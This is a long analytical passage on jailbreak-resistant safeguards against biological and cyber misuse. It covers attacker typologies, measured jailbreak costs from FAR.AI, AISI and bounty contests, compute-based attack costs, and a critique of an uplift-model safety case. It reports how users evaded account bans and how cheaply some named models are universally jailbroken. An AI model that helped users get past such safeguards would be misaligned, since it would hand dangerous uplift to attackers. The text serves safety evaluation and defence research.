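The biological evidence is harder to interpret. Anthropic's report describes five cases of scientists who used Claude for research that could support biological weapons, including work on dangerous viruses and toxins. Several had links to state or military institutions. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm, and the same research could lead to vaccines or painkillers. In 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

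These users were persistent. One platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned its accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days and later used more permissive models for prompts that Claude would refuse. In another case, Anthropic's classifiers confined a bird flu researcher to two of its weakest models, and Anthropic judged that the help from those models was mainly clerical. So safeguards can reduce the uplift a persistent user gets, even if bans don't keep the user away for long.

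### RAND's five levels

The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which also gives the state cyber budgets, divides attackers into five levels of "operational capacity". Each level describes the most an attacker could put into one operation.

| Level | Example | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person broadly capable in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
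| 2 | Professional opportunist | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber institution | 100 people from various relevant professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion |

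RAND designed the levels to help AI companies protect model weights, the learned parameters of a trained model, from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the theft of research methods. Neither report was designed to measure who could afford a jailbreak, which may need only a customer account rather than the break-in at a company that theft requires.

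The novice in the example safety case doesn't fit on RAND's scale. With up to $30,000, the novice can have three times the budget of a level 2 attacker, but may lack the broad information security skills that even level 1 assumes. The scale can't represent this combination because each level includes all the capacities of the levels below it. Aum fits even less well, because its spending on sarin would put it above level 4, although nothing suggests it could have run a cyber operation at that level.

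Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that a single scale simplifies attackers who differ in several ways. They group terrorists with hackers and disgruntled employees at level 3. The scale is useful for comparing budgets, but showing that a model can withstand a level 2 attacker does not show that it can withstand a novice with more money and time.

### Whether money is the limit

Many analysts believe that attackers who want mass casualties usually fail because they lack skill and organisation, and rarely because they lack money. Aum's failure to build a working biological weapon supports this view. Zhang also cites Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied past weapons programmes and found that a lack of tacit knowledge held them back. Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down, such as a technician's sense that an experiment is going wrong.

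Zhang rates money separately from AI skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment and time. One example attacker is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who has several months to spare and access to a university laboratory, but less than $1,000. A scale based only on budget would put this person at the bottom.

The low prices of some jailbreaks support the same conclusion. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report behind FAR.AI's ranking, that finding a universal jailbreak with their toolkit costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Almost any attacker could pay that, so someone who fails to break those models probably lacks the skill, time or persistence.

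However, the historical record may understate the importance of money because it consists mostly of attacks that people thought they could afford. If the price of a laboratory deters someone at the start, researchers have no plot to count. Attackers who can hire safely, such as ransomware groups, can also use money to buy skill.

AI may be making skill a less important limit on attackers. Anthropic concludes from its cyber cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. One group it investigated targeted about fifty organisations and found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a Chinese university, though one had interned at a security company and so was not a beginner. These cases show what is possible, but Anthropic selected the most notable ones, so they are poor evidence of what is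 typical.

Once a model supplies the skill, money may matter more because it buys more computing. Zhang cites work by AISI showing that models succeed more often at cyber tasks when testers give them more computing. An attacker with $100,000 would then have a real advantage over one with $1,000, even if neither knows much about hacking.

Biology is more contested. Zhang describes a March 2026 study in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet. Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further, arguing in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* accepts that AI seems to be lowering the knowledge barrier, but says the effect on real attacks depends on whether the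 material and organisational barriers fall as well. The disagreement is largely about how much practical skill someone can acquire from written advice, a question that computer-based tests can't settle.

For now, the claim that money rarely limits attackers seems right for biology but increasingly doubtful for cyberattacks. A safeguard that takes weeks of specialised work to break may stop more would-be bioterrorists than one that anyone could break for $10,000, even if a consultant would charge the same to break either.

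### Whether the willing and the able overlap

*Dark Speculation* (2025), following the writer Holden Karnofsky, attributes the rarity of catastrophic attacks to "little to no overlap" between the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one. An AI model could give the second group the skills of the first. If so, people who want to cause harm but don't know how have the most to gain from a jailbreak. That would justify a safety case that concentrates on novices, as Clymer and colleagues' does.

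*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security specialists. Seventy per cent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled attackers and states.

Still, a few people have been both capable and willing. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove this. If the FBI was right, one of the most capable people in the field was willing to attack, and he did it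 without a large budget or an AI model. Aum's chemists were also both capable and willing.

An organisation can also combine people who have the intent with people who have the skill, without finding anyone who has both. Anthropic points out that Biopreparat, the nominally civilian part of the Soviet programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. The leaders had the intent and relied on these scientists for the skill. A developer reviewing one such scientist's requests would see ordinary research, and the scientist would have no reason to think of using Claude as an attack.

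The claim is false for cybercrime, because thousands of people are both able and willing to break into computers for money. Far fewer seem to want to cause a disaster, so a narrower version of the claim may hold for catastrophic cyberattacks. That version covers only private attackers, however. States employ skilled hackers and might order them to disable a power grid in a war.

### Why a few attackers can dominate the expected harm

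Potential lone attackers far outnumber states and rich sects, but those few groups may account for most of the expected harm. Suppose that in some period 100 lone attackers each have a 0.1% chance of killing 10,000 people. Together they account for 1,000 expected deaths. One well-funded group with a 10% chance of killing a million people accounts for 100,000. A safeguard that stopped every lone attacker but had no effect on the group would prevent about 1% of the total expected deaths.

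A developer is mainly responsible for the harm its model adds, which may be divided between the lone attackers and the group differently from the total harm. Suppose the lone attackers would have no chance without the model, so the 1,000 deaths expected from their attacks are all due to it. If the group's chance would be 9% without the model, the model adds one percentage point, or 10,000 expected deaths, and the group still accounts for most of the added harm. But if the model raises the group's chance by only 0.05 percentage points, it adds 500 expected deaths, and the lone attackers account for more of the added harm. The division depends on how much the model helps capable attackers, which is difficult to test because there are few experts to recruit and the research is dangerous.

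Raising the cost of an attack is also least likely to deter these few. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a RAND study that sorts possible biological attackers into six profiles, from poorly resourced individuals and small groups up to states with research nearly as advanced as America's. Defenders may be able to block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but they mostly can't block a state programme and have to deter it in other ways, such as by threatening retaliation. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that AI widens the range of possible attackers at both ends, from lone wolves to state-backed groups. A rich, apocalyptic sect would be especially dangerous, because it could spend as much as a small state and might not fear punishment.

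Nobody knows how many such groups exist. Zhang calls the top spending tier, above $10 million, a preliminary attempt because there is so little evidence for it. National security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states. If Aum is the only private group to have spent tens of millions of dollars on weapons of mass killing in the 36 years since 1990, the best single estimate is one such group every 36 years. But if these groups appear at random at a constant rate, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about one every six years to less than one every thousand years. An estimate of expected harm that depends on this rate could be about six times too low or more than 25 times too high, even if the developer has measured the attack cost perfectly.

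## Measuring what it costs to break a model

Measurements of attack cost are imperfect because testers can record only what they spent themselves. Testers usually have more skill than an attacker, sometimes have inside information, and stop when their time or budget runs out. If they find a jailbreak, their spending is a rough upper limit on what it would cost someone with the same skill and access; if they fail, it is a lower limit, but only for the methods they tried. Most published figures cover the one-off cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which is *S* in the payoff condition.

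### FAR.AI's price in dollars

FAR.AI's leaderboard reports the cost of that search in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. They drew 1,000 of these attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. The test set was 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

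Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the testers worked in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average spend per jailbreak found | Modelled cost of finding one, by domain |
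|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; biology above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; biology above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every domain |

The average spend is the total FAR.AI spent on random attacks against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks those attacks produced. For Grok, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each imply a total of about $3,700. For Gemini, the total comes to about $5,000.

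The modelled cost is an estimate for an imaginary attacker who wants a single jailbreak, tries attacks in random order and stops at the first success. This attacker tests each attack on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. Otherwise the attacker tests it on about a hundred requests to make sure it is reliable. The cost is the price per attempt, times the number of attacks tried, times the attempts spent on each attack, with a correction for near-duplicates:

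cost = *c* × [*K*₁ + *s*(*K* − *K*₁)] × (*N* ÷ *W*) × *R*

Here *c* is the average price of an attempt, *K*₁ is the number of quick tests (eight), and *K* is the number of tests in the full check (103). *s* is the average chance that an attack passes the quick tests. *N* is the number of attacks in the pool, and *W* is the number expected to pass both the quick tests and the full check. *R* is the correction for near-duplicates, which is 1 if the working attacks are all different and higher if they are variations on one technique.

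Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 10% of attacks pass the quick tests, 20 attacks out of 1,000 should pass every test, and *R* is 1.5. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per attack and tries 50 attacks, which costs $87.50. Multiplying by *R* to correct the estimate raises it to about $131.

The correction is questionable because an attacker who picks at random from 1,000 attacks will find one of the 20 working ones just as quickly whether they are 20 different ideas or 20 versions of one idea. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block all 20 versions with one fix.

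For Grok's cyber domain, the average spend was $24 and the modelled cost is $206. The modelled cost is the better guide for someone who needs one reliable jailbreak in a particular domain, because it includes the cost of making sure they have one. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, uses the averages and claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok in every domain. The full report contradicts that claim. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology, and most of the random attacks that succeeded did so in only one domain.

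### What "above $14,200" means

All twelve combinations of model and domain without a universal jailbreak share the figure "above $14,200". By a standard statistical rule, if 1,000 random attacks all fail, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.3% of all possible attacks work, because a higher share would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. If 0.3% work, an attacker has to test about 334 attacks on average to find one that does. Multiplying 334 by the cost of testing one attack gives the $14,200 floor.

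The floor therefore depends on how long FAR.AI searched. It would have been $142,000 if FAR.AI had tried 10,000 random attacks without success and $1,420 if it had stopped after 100, even though the model would have been equally secure in both cases.

It is also a lower bound on the average cost, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker will have to spend. A lucky attacker can spend much less than the average.

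The $14,200 figure is hard to reproduce from the formula. An attacker who drops each of 334 attacks after eight tests makes about 2,670 attempts, so each attempt would have to cost about $5.30. FAR.AI paid far less per attempt for the models it broke. Its random attacks on Grok used at least 40,000 prompts and cost $3,700, or at most about nine cents per prompt. For Gemini, the maximum was about 13 cents.

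The figure makes more sense for an attacker who runs all 103 tests on every attack. That attacker makes about 34,400 attempts, at an implied price of 41 cents each. The report gives the same floor for attackers with and without the quick tests, which fits this explanation. It also gives the same floor for Grok's biology domain as for Fable 5, although the formula uses each model's own price. Timm and colleagues seem to have applied the same ceiling to every unbroken combination.

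If so, the floor is too high for an attacker who gives up early on bad attacks. At 41 cents an attempt, that attacker would spend about $1,100 on average. For Grok's biology domain, at nine cents an attempt, the formula gives only about $240. The correction for near-duplicates could raise these numbers, but it is undefined when no attack succeeds, because it becomes zero divided by zero.

This difference can determine whether a real attacker can afford the search. The would-be mass murderer in the earlier example had $8,000 left after paying for equipment, which would cover the average search if the floor were $1,100 but not if it were $14,200.

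The ranking of the models is much more reliable than the prices. When FAR.AI varied its main assumptions, the two strong models always cost more to break than Gemini, and Grok cost the least. Finding hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two models and none for the other two is strong evidence of a real difference, whatever an attempt costs.

### Errors in the dollar figures

Several of FAR.AI's choices make its prices higher than some attackers would need to pay. The 103 tests are enough to distinguish, with conventional statistical confidence, a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. A criminal may accept less certainty. When Timm and colleagues varied the strictness of the check, the number of tests ranged from 21 to 441, and the cost rose roughly in proportion. Someone who settled for 21 tests would pay about a fifth of the published price.

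Skill lowers the price further. Of the red-teamer's attacks on Grok, 77% were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Someone that skilled would probably succeed on the first or second try. At nine cents an attempt, the prompts would cost about $12, plus the value of the red-teamer's time.

Some models answered a few harmful requests without a jailbreak. FAR.AI put each harmful request to each model ten times without an attack, and Grok answered seven of the 36 technical questions about radiological and nuclear threats at least once. Each of those seven answers had an attack cost of less than a dollar. GPT-5.6 Sol also answered one technical cyber question without an attack, although no attack on it met the test for a universal jailbreak.

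The automatic grader also missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks that people found when they read 600 of the responses, and a third of those in biology. A jailbreak that worked on every biology request might therefore appear to work on only about 67% of them and fall short of the 75% bar. This could help explain why FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok or Gemini. It is probably not the whole explanation, because the grader also missed 27% of the real jailbreaks in explosives, where FAR.AI found plenty of universal ones. Both companies also filter biology heavily. When no attack was used, their systems blocked more than 80% of the biology requests before the model wrote anything.

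Other omissions make the prices too low. The modelled attacker already has FAR.AI's collection of techniques, the software that combines them, and a grader that can tell a useful answer from a useless one. Eleven people made technical contributions to the project, and their pay would far exceed $58. An attacker without these tools would have to build them or work by hand.

FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so the $14,200 floor does not cover them. Timm and colleagues say these attacks can be particularly effective against well-defended models, though they cost much more to run. For the two strong models, they may be the attacks that matter most.

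### Hours of expert work

Human experts constantly adapt their attacks, so the hours they need are a useful check on FAR.AI's prices. AISI compared the biological safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. Its experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one and more than seven hours for the other, about 40 times as long.

At $200 an hour, the rate in the earlier example, 10 minutes costs about $33 and seven hours costs $1,400. But the two times cover different kinds of work. The expert who broke the weaker model used a publicly known weakness, so someone else had already done the hard work of discovering it. The experts had to develop a new attack for the stronger model. If they had published it, the next attacker might also have needed only minutes.

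A comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend, and progress has been uneven. Davies puts the time to break a model at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests, and estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI found that resistance to attack depended much more on developers' investment in safeguards than on model capability. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance between models.

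Cyber safeguards have also become harder to break, but experts can still break them in hours. AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak of the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, although OpenAI was improving the system between rounds. Some of these jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits.

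FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model. If "within hours" means ten hours, AISI's work on GPT-5.6 Sol would cost $2,000 at the same hourly rate, about a seventh of FAR.AI's lower bound for that model.

The two results are compatible. FAR.AI tested the released product, after OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported. AISI's experts could also change their approach during testing, and they had information that customers don't get: the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the model that checks for violations, and immediate reports of what the classifiers flagged. Still, AISI expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks. FAR.AI's figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a skilled team would have to spend to break GPT-5.6 Sol.

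Because of that inside information, AISI's hours underestimate how long an outsider would need, but nobody has published how much time the information saves. A fair test would compare the times of two similar teams, one with inside access and one with an ordinary account. The hours also don't account for what the experts already knew. OpenAI notes that its private red teams have worked on several of its models and improve their methods from one to the next.

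The four private teams that tested Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI did not publish how many hours they worked, so outsiders cannot use the teams' failure to set a lower limit on the cost of a jailbreak. Failure after a month of full-time work by twenty people would be much stronger evidence of a high cost than failure after a few afternoons.

### Crowds and bounties

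*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with a much larger group, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. These classifiers are trained on examples generated from a written list of what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

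In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week. The 339 people who took part spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to break it. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

This single test supports very different prices for one universal jailbreak. At $200 an hour, the whole crowd's work comes to $740,000. The payout was $55,000, or about $15 for each hour the crowd worked. The winner had only a week, so they spent at most 168 hours, worth $33,600 at the same $200 rate, and presumably far fewer.

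The right figure depends on who is attacking. The crowd's total hours are a fair estimate for someone no better than the average participant, who spent about 11 hours and, judging by the one success, had roughly a 0.3% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. For someone as good as the winner, the winner's own hours are a better estimate. Most lone attackers are probably worse at this than people who volunteer for a jailbreaking contest, but a criminal group could try to find and hire someone like the winner.

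In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a successor that costs much less to run. Red-teamers spent 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. That is too few hours to show that the successor is harder to break than the system in the 2025 public test. If universal jailbreaks turned up at the 2025 rate of one per 3,700 hours, there would still be a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The rule FAR.AI used gives a lower limit of about 570 hours per universal jailbreak on average, which is less than the 3,700 hours needed in 2025. To show with 95% confidence that the successor was harder to break, the testers would have needed to spend about 11,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

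Even that calculation counts everyone's hours equally. A hundred beginners who each try for an hour are much less likely to find a subtle weakness than one expert who works for a hundred hours. Test results would be more informative if testers reported the hours of the best few participants separately.

Companies also offer standing rewards for breaking their models. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions in its Codex desktop app. An unclaimed reward is weak evidence of what an attack costs, because skilled people may not have tried. Once somebody claims it, the company knows that at least one person was willing to do the work for a chance at that sum.

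That sum is what a legal buyer pays. Someone selling to a terrorist would risk prison, so they would probably want more, if they were willing to sell at all. But a person who has already found a jailbreak for a contest doesn't have to search for another, and could sell the same one again for any price that made the risk worthwhile.

### Computing

Computation is a more standard unit than hours or bounties, which depend on who took part. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured attack cost in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. They argue that success rates can hide differences in effort. If one model gives a harmful answer on the first attempt and another on the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts scores both as 100% broken, although the second took ten times as much effort.

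The cost of running a model is easy to estimate. If a model has *N* parameters and processes *L* tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the number of operations is about

2*NL*

Ehghaghi and colleagues added up these operations for the model under attack, any model helping the attacker, and a third model that judged whether each answer was harmful. They then plotted each attack's success rate on harmful requests against the amount of computing it had used. Their main measure is the amount of computing an attack needs to succeed on half the requests.

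The study tested ten open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. It used three attacks. The cheapest used ready-made templates, a more expensive one used a second language model, and the most expensive needed access to the target model's parameters. Each attack had up to ten tries per request.

In the Qwen2.5 family, the most compute-intensive attack took 20 times as much compute against the 7-billion-parameter model as against the 0.5-billion-parameter one (400 trillion operations, up from 20 trillion), while the template attack took only 2.8 times as much. Some of any increase arises because larger models take more compute to run, so it does not prove that the larger model is better at refusing.

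More training did not always make a model harder to break either. Tulu 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The template attack needed 52 trillion operations to succeed on half the requests after the first stage of instruction training, 41 trillion after the next and 26 trillion after the last. A developer that tested only the first of these versions would have overestimated the computation needed to attack the final model by a factor of two.

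Extra safety training made a Qwen3 model harder to break with two attacks but easier to break with a third. The template attack required 25 trillion operations, up from 21 trillion, and the attack with a second model required 45 trillion, up from 31 trillion. The third attack, which used the most computation, never succeeded on half the requests against the original model, but it did so against the safety-trained version after 189 trillion operations.

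An attacker who knows these numbers will choose the cheapest attack, and for that attacker the safety training raised the cost by only about 16%. An average over all the attacks would have been misleading, because attackers can avoid the ones that the model resists well. The cost also varied by up to five times between categories of harm within a single model, so an average over categories can be high even when one category is cheap to attack.

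All these attacks cost very little money. The most expensive took up to ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or three minutes each. At $1.50 an hour, that is less than eight cents a request. The absolute numbers of operations should be read with some caution. By the paper's own formula, a single verdict from the judging model should take about 32 trillion operations, more than the total recorded for some attacks. The comparisons between models should be more reliable than the totals.

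The small models also had no separate classifiers, account bans or human reviewers. OpenAI tested a system closer to the products that attackers would face, using more than 700,000 hours of A100 computing to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1.05 million. With all the safeguards running, the best jailbreak from the search succeeded on 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. After OpenAI made further changes, it succeeded on none.

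The 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6 are hard to compare with the 200,000 for Astra because the Astra figure is only a partial count. OpenAI also says its search methods have become more efficient, so Astra's lower figure could reflect less testing, more efficient testing or a less complete count.

GPT-5.6 Sol now has attack costs in all three units: more than $14,200 from FAR.AI, a matter of hours from AISI, and about $1 million of computing from OpenAI. The figures differ so much because the testers had different goals. FAR.AI wanted a test it could repeat on every model, so it used a fixed set of attacks. AISI's experts were trying to break the model. OpenAI wanted to find and fix as many weaknesses as possible, so it had no reason to stop at the first one. Attackers will use the easiest method they have the skill for, so AISI's figure is the most relevant for a capable team. FAR.AI's method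 is closer to what a novice with a borrowed toolkit could do.

### The quality of the answers

A jailbreak is less useful to an attacker if it makes the model's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Because it is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon are correct, they trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, broke the refusals with eight existing jailbreaks, and graded the answers. The jailbreaks got the models to answer, but accuracy fell by up to 92%.

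If the tax leaves only 8% of the correct answers, each one costs an attacker about 12 times as much as the success rate suggests. A developer that counted every compliant answer as a successful attack would therefore underestimate its safeguards.

That protection seems to be fading. Timm and colleagues cite a study of newer models, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), as evidence that the tax disappears as models become more capable. In OpenAI's tests with blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 completed 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under the best universal jailbreak and 83.6% without it. AISI likewise found that its jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public hacking tests.

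FAR.AI did not test whether the answers it obtained were accurate. Its graders checked that each answer was detailed, relevant and included enough of the expected harmful content, and the human reviewers were not experts in the subjects. Some of its universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini may therefore produce answers that sound confident but are wrong. This would raise the true cost of breaking those two models, but an attacker with hundreds of jailbreaks to choose from could probably find one that gives accurate answers.

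Long tasks are a harder test of quality than single questions. OpenAI argues that serious cyber misuse takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and that if each step needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's cost rises exponentially, but this is true only if a failed step ruins the whole task. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the attacker gets past the safeguards 90% of the time at each one. If every failure means starting again, only about one run in 194 succeeds. If the attacker can retry just the failed step, finishing the task takes an average of about 56 attempts at individual steps.

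Real tasks are probably somewhere in between. An attacker can rephrase a request, but a blocked step may end the session or lead to a ban. Testers should therefore measure how many whole tasks an attacker can finish, as OpenAI did with CyberGym, rather than multiply the success rates of single steps, which could make a weak safeguard seem almost unbreakable.

Attackers also need to know which answers are right. A hacker can test an exploit by running it, but a novice with a flawed laboratory protocol may discover the mistake only after weeks of failed work, if at all. Even a small loss of accuracy could therefore add more time and expense for a would-be bioterrorist than the jailbreak itself.

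## Turning a measured cost into an estimate of harm prevented

A developer may know that experts need seven hours to break its safeguards but not how many attacks that effort prevents. In their example safety case, Clymer and colleagues connect the two with an "uplift model", a short calculation of how much expected harm an AI assistant adds in a year with its safeguards running. The developer releases the assistant only if this estimate is below its risk threshold, the highest level of expected harm it will accept.

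### The inputs and the equations

Experts on the threat estimate how many people attempt the attack each year (*a*) and how much damage a successful attack does (*D*), in deaths or dollars. They also estimate how long attackers will keep trying before they give up, expressed as a probability density, *f*(*t*), because it varies from person to person. Finally, they estimate the chance, *p*₀(*t*), that someone who spends time *t* succeeds without an AI assistant.

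The experts then use tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities to estimate *p*₁(*t*), the same chance for someone using the assistant without safeguards, and *Q*, the number of harmful requests that person makes per week.

The attack cost, *E*(*r*), is the total extra time an attacker needs to get *r* harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer measures it with a red team. Experts write a set of requests that represents the stages of the attack, and each tester tries to get the assistant to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected assistant would give). The developer plots the number of requests answered against time spent for each tester, then combines the curves and extrapolates beyond the end of the test.

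Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer lets testers keep their accounts and adds time to their score whenever they would have lost one. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

With the misprint described below corrected, the equations are

*U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀

*R*₀ = *aD* ∫ *p*₀(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*R*₂ = *aD* ∫ *p*₂(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

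*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

Here *R*₀ is the expected harm per year if the assistant doesn't exist, *R*₂ is the expected harm if it exists with safeguards, and *U* is the harm the assistant adds. Each integral runs over all *t* from zero upwards and averages the chance of success over attackers who persist for different lengths of time.

In the second equation, Clymer and colleagues print the success curve for the unprotected assistant where the curve for no assistant should be. This appears to be a slip, since they define the no-assistant curve just above the equation. As printed, the equation compares the protected assistant with the unprotected one, so any safeguard that slowed attackers down would make the added harm negative.

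The last equation includes the effect of the safeguards. Suppose a project takes 200 requests and an attacker makes five a week, so the project would take 40 weeks with an unprotected assistant. If getting all 200 requests past the safeguards adds 20 weeks, the attacker has the same chance of success at week 60 as they would have had at week 40 without safeguards.

### An illustrative calculation

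The numbers in this example are invented. Ten people a year attempt an attack. The time they will spend falls off exponentially with a mean of 20 weeks, so 37% of them are still working after 20 weeks and 14% after 40. The project takes 100 weeks without AI and 40 weeks with an unprotected assistant, and one finished project in ten succeeds. The expected number of successes a year is then

10 × 0.1 × e^(−weeks needed ÷ 20)

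| Situation | Weeks needed | Successes a year | Share of the added risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 0.007 | – |
| Unprotected assistant | 40 | 0.135 | None |
| Safeguards add 1 week | 41 | 0.129 | 5% |
| Safeguards add 20 weeks | 60 | 0.050 | 67% |
| Safeguards add 60 weeks | 100 | 0.007 | All |

The unprotected assistant makes success 20 times as likely because it saves the attacker 60 weeks of work. Safeguards have to add back 13 weeks to remove half of the added risk, 39 weeks to remove 90%, and all 60 to remove it completely. Adding a full week of work would annoy any ordinary customer but remove very little of the added risk.

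If the safeguards added 80 weeks, the equations would give 0.002 successes a year, fewer than if the assistant didn't exist. A developer shouldn't claim credit for that difference, because an attacker can always work without the assistant.

The time that safeguards must add depends on how persistent attackers are. If attackers persisted for an average of 100 weeks instead of 20, an extra 20 weeks would remove only 40% of the added risk, because many would put in the extra time. The shape of the distribution matters too. If all ten attackers gave up after exactly 45 weeks, safeguards that added six weeks would stop every one of them. The budget condition uses a sharp limit like this, and a developer that knew the limit could get by with a much cheaper safeguard. But nobody knows how long would-be mass murderers persist, and it would be rash to assume that they all stop at the same point.

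Averages can also mislead. Clymer and colleagues define *E*(*r*) as a random quantity, because an attacker may find a jailbreak on the first day or never find one, but their last equation uses a single number. A search that always took exactly 60 weeks would remove all the added risk. If the search instead took 60 weeks on average, and attackers had the same small chance of success every day (an exponential distribution), there would be 0.034 successes a year, five times as many as without the assistant, mostly from people who found a jailbreak early.

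The estimate depends heavily on who is searching for a jailbreak. In Anthropic's public contest in February 2025, participants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of work, which is 92 weeks for one person working full time. If novices also need that long, the example gives 0.024 successes a year, and the safeguards remove 87% of the added risk. If novices are as good as the winner, who had at most 168 hours, there are at least 0.110 successes a year, and the safeguards remove no more than 20% of the added risk. If the winner's jailbreak is available to everyone, the safeguards remove almost none of it.

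### Whether ten hours of jailbreaking matters

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, on 24 February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time to work on the policy, discussed it the same day in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He claimed that earlier versions had partly succeeded, because they had pushed the company to make its models harder to jailbreak for chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been. He was unsure whether this had been worth all the effort.

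Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed the claim in the comments. Habryka believed that someone could jailbreak almost any model in about ten hours. That is a tiny fraction of the time it takes to build a biological weapon, so the safeguards would be at most a minor inconvenience to anyone serious about building one. Habryka also thought it at least 75% likely that jailbreaking would never become more than a moderate obstacle, but admitted having spent only about five hours thinking about the subject.

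In the illustrative calculation, ten hours is a quarter of a working week. Adding that much work to an attack reduces the expected number of successes from 0.135 to 0.134 a year and removes about 1% of the added risk. So if the attacker loses only those ten hours, the uplift model supports Habryka's view.

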